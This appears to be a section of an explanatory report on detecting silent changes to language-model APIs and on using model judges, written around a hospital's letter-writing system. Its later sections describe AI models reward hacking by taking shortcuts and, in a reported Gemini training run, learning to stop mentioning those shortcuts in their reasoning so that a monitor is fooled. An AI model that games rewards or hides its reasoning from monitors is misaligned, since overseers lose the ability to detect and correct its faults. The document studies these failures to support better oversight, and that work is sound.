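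| Method | Prompts | AUROC | Cost of sending each prompt hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two methods could be due to chance, but the first costs about 2,400 times less. The older test scored low because these alterations were so subtle. It reliably detected deleted parameters only when half were gone, whereas the method using token probabilities detected the loss of one in a thousand.

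The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public parameters. They set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, but no one confirmed the changes. Of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details. One alarm probably came from a change in how the provider's software split text into tokens that did not affect the probabilities.

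Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned these probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there. A provider that recognised the letter "x" as a test could also send it to an unchanged copy of the model.

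### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are practically tied for the highest score, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

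The procedure is as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep five that produced more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three replies to it will all match 25% of the time even if nothing has changed, so matching replies to one prompt are no reason for an alarm. If the check uses five such prompts and they are independent, all five will produce matching replies only about once in 1,000 checks.

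On slightly altered versions of nine models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The test by Gao and colleagues reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method also detected a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.87.

The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to a different, larger one. A customer who missed the notice would have received answers from the new model under the old name.

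These tests still miss faults that affect few requests. When Claude's routing fault affected 0.8% of traffic, a check of 15 requests had only an 11% chance of including an affected one. At the peak of 16%, about two of the 15 would have been affected, which might not have been enough to trigger an alarm. A check of the API would also have found nothing wrong during the Claude Code episode in 2026, because the faults were in the product built on the API. The hospital should therefore test the letters its own software produces as well as the provider's model.

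### Models as judges

A silent change may make the hospital's letters better, worse or just different. To find out which, the hospital could have doctors or a second language model read a sample of letters every week. The second model would receive the doctor's notes, the letter and a specific question, such as whether every dose in the letter matches the notes. A specific question makes it easier to compare the model's answers with a doctor's.

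Suppose doctors grade several hundred letters, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If 2% of all letters are bad, the judge flags 6.7% of all letters, and most of those flags are false alarms. The hospital can still estimate how common bad letters are:

share of bad letters = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (power − false alarm rate)

If the judge starts to flag 10.1% of letters, the estimate is (0.101 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 6%, three times the earlier figure. This works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. The hospital probably rents the judge too, so it should regularly have the judge regrade a fixed set of old letters, because different verdicts would show that the judge has changed.

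A judge's reliability depends on the information it is given. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, describes using GPT-4o to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a programming task by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work. GPT-4o was very effective when it could read the other model's reasoning, and much more effective than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

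Whether a check by another model catches a fault also depends on which model does the judging. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic had two of its models review the code that contained the bug in deleting old reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and the slightly older Opus 4.6 missed it. This was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, so the test doesn't give a general success rate, but it shows that a hospital can't assume last year's figures apply to a new judge. A judge may also share the mistakes of the model it grades.

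### When training reaches the check

A judge that reads a model's reasoning is useful only while the reasoning shows what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

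Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the forum post series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

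If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted the telltale terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the penalty's effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. So the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline in the first run.

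Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Some models may be able to hide their intentions even without being trained with such penalties. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning showed, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

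A check becomes less useful once a model is trained against it, because the model can learn to pass the check while keeping the fault. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train a GPT-4o update and to help decide whether to release it, so the ratings had this weakness. Reserving some tests for monitoring helps, but it helps less if the provider keeps adjusting the training until the model does well on those tests too. For example, if the provider trains 20 versions and releases the one that a judge flags least often, it may have picked the version whose faults the judge is most likely to miss.
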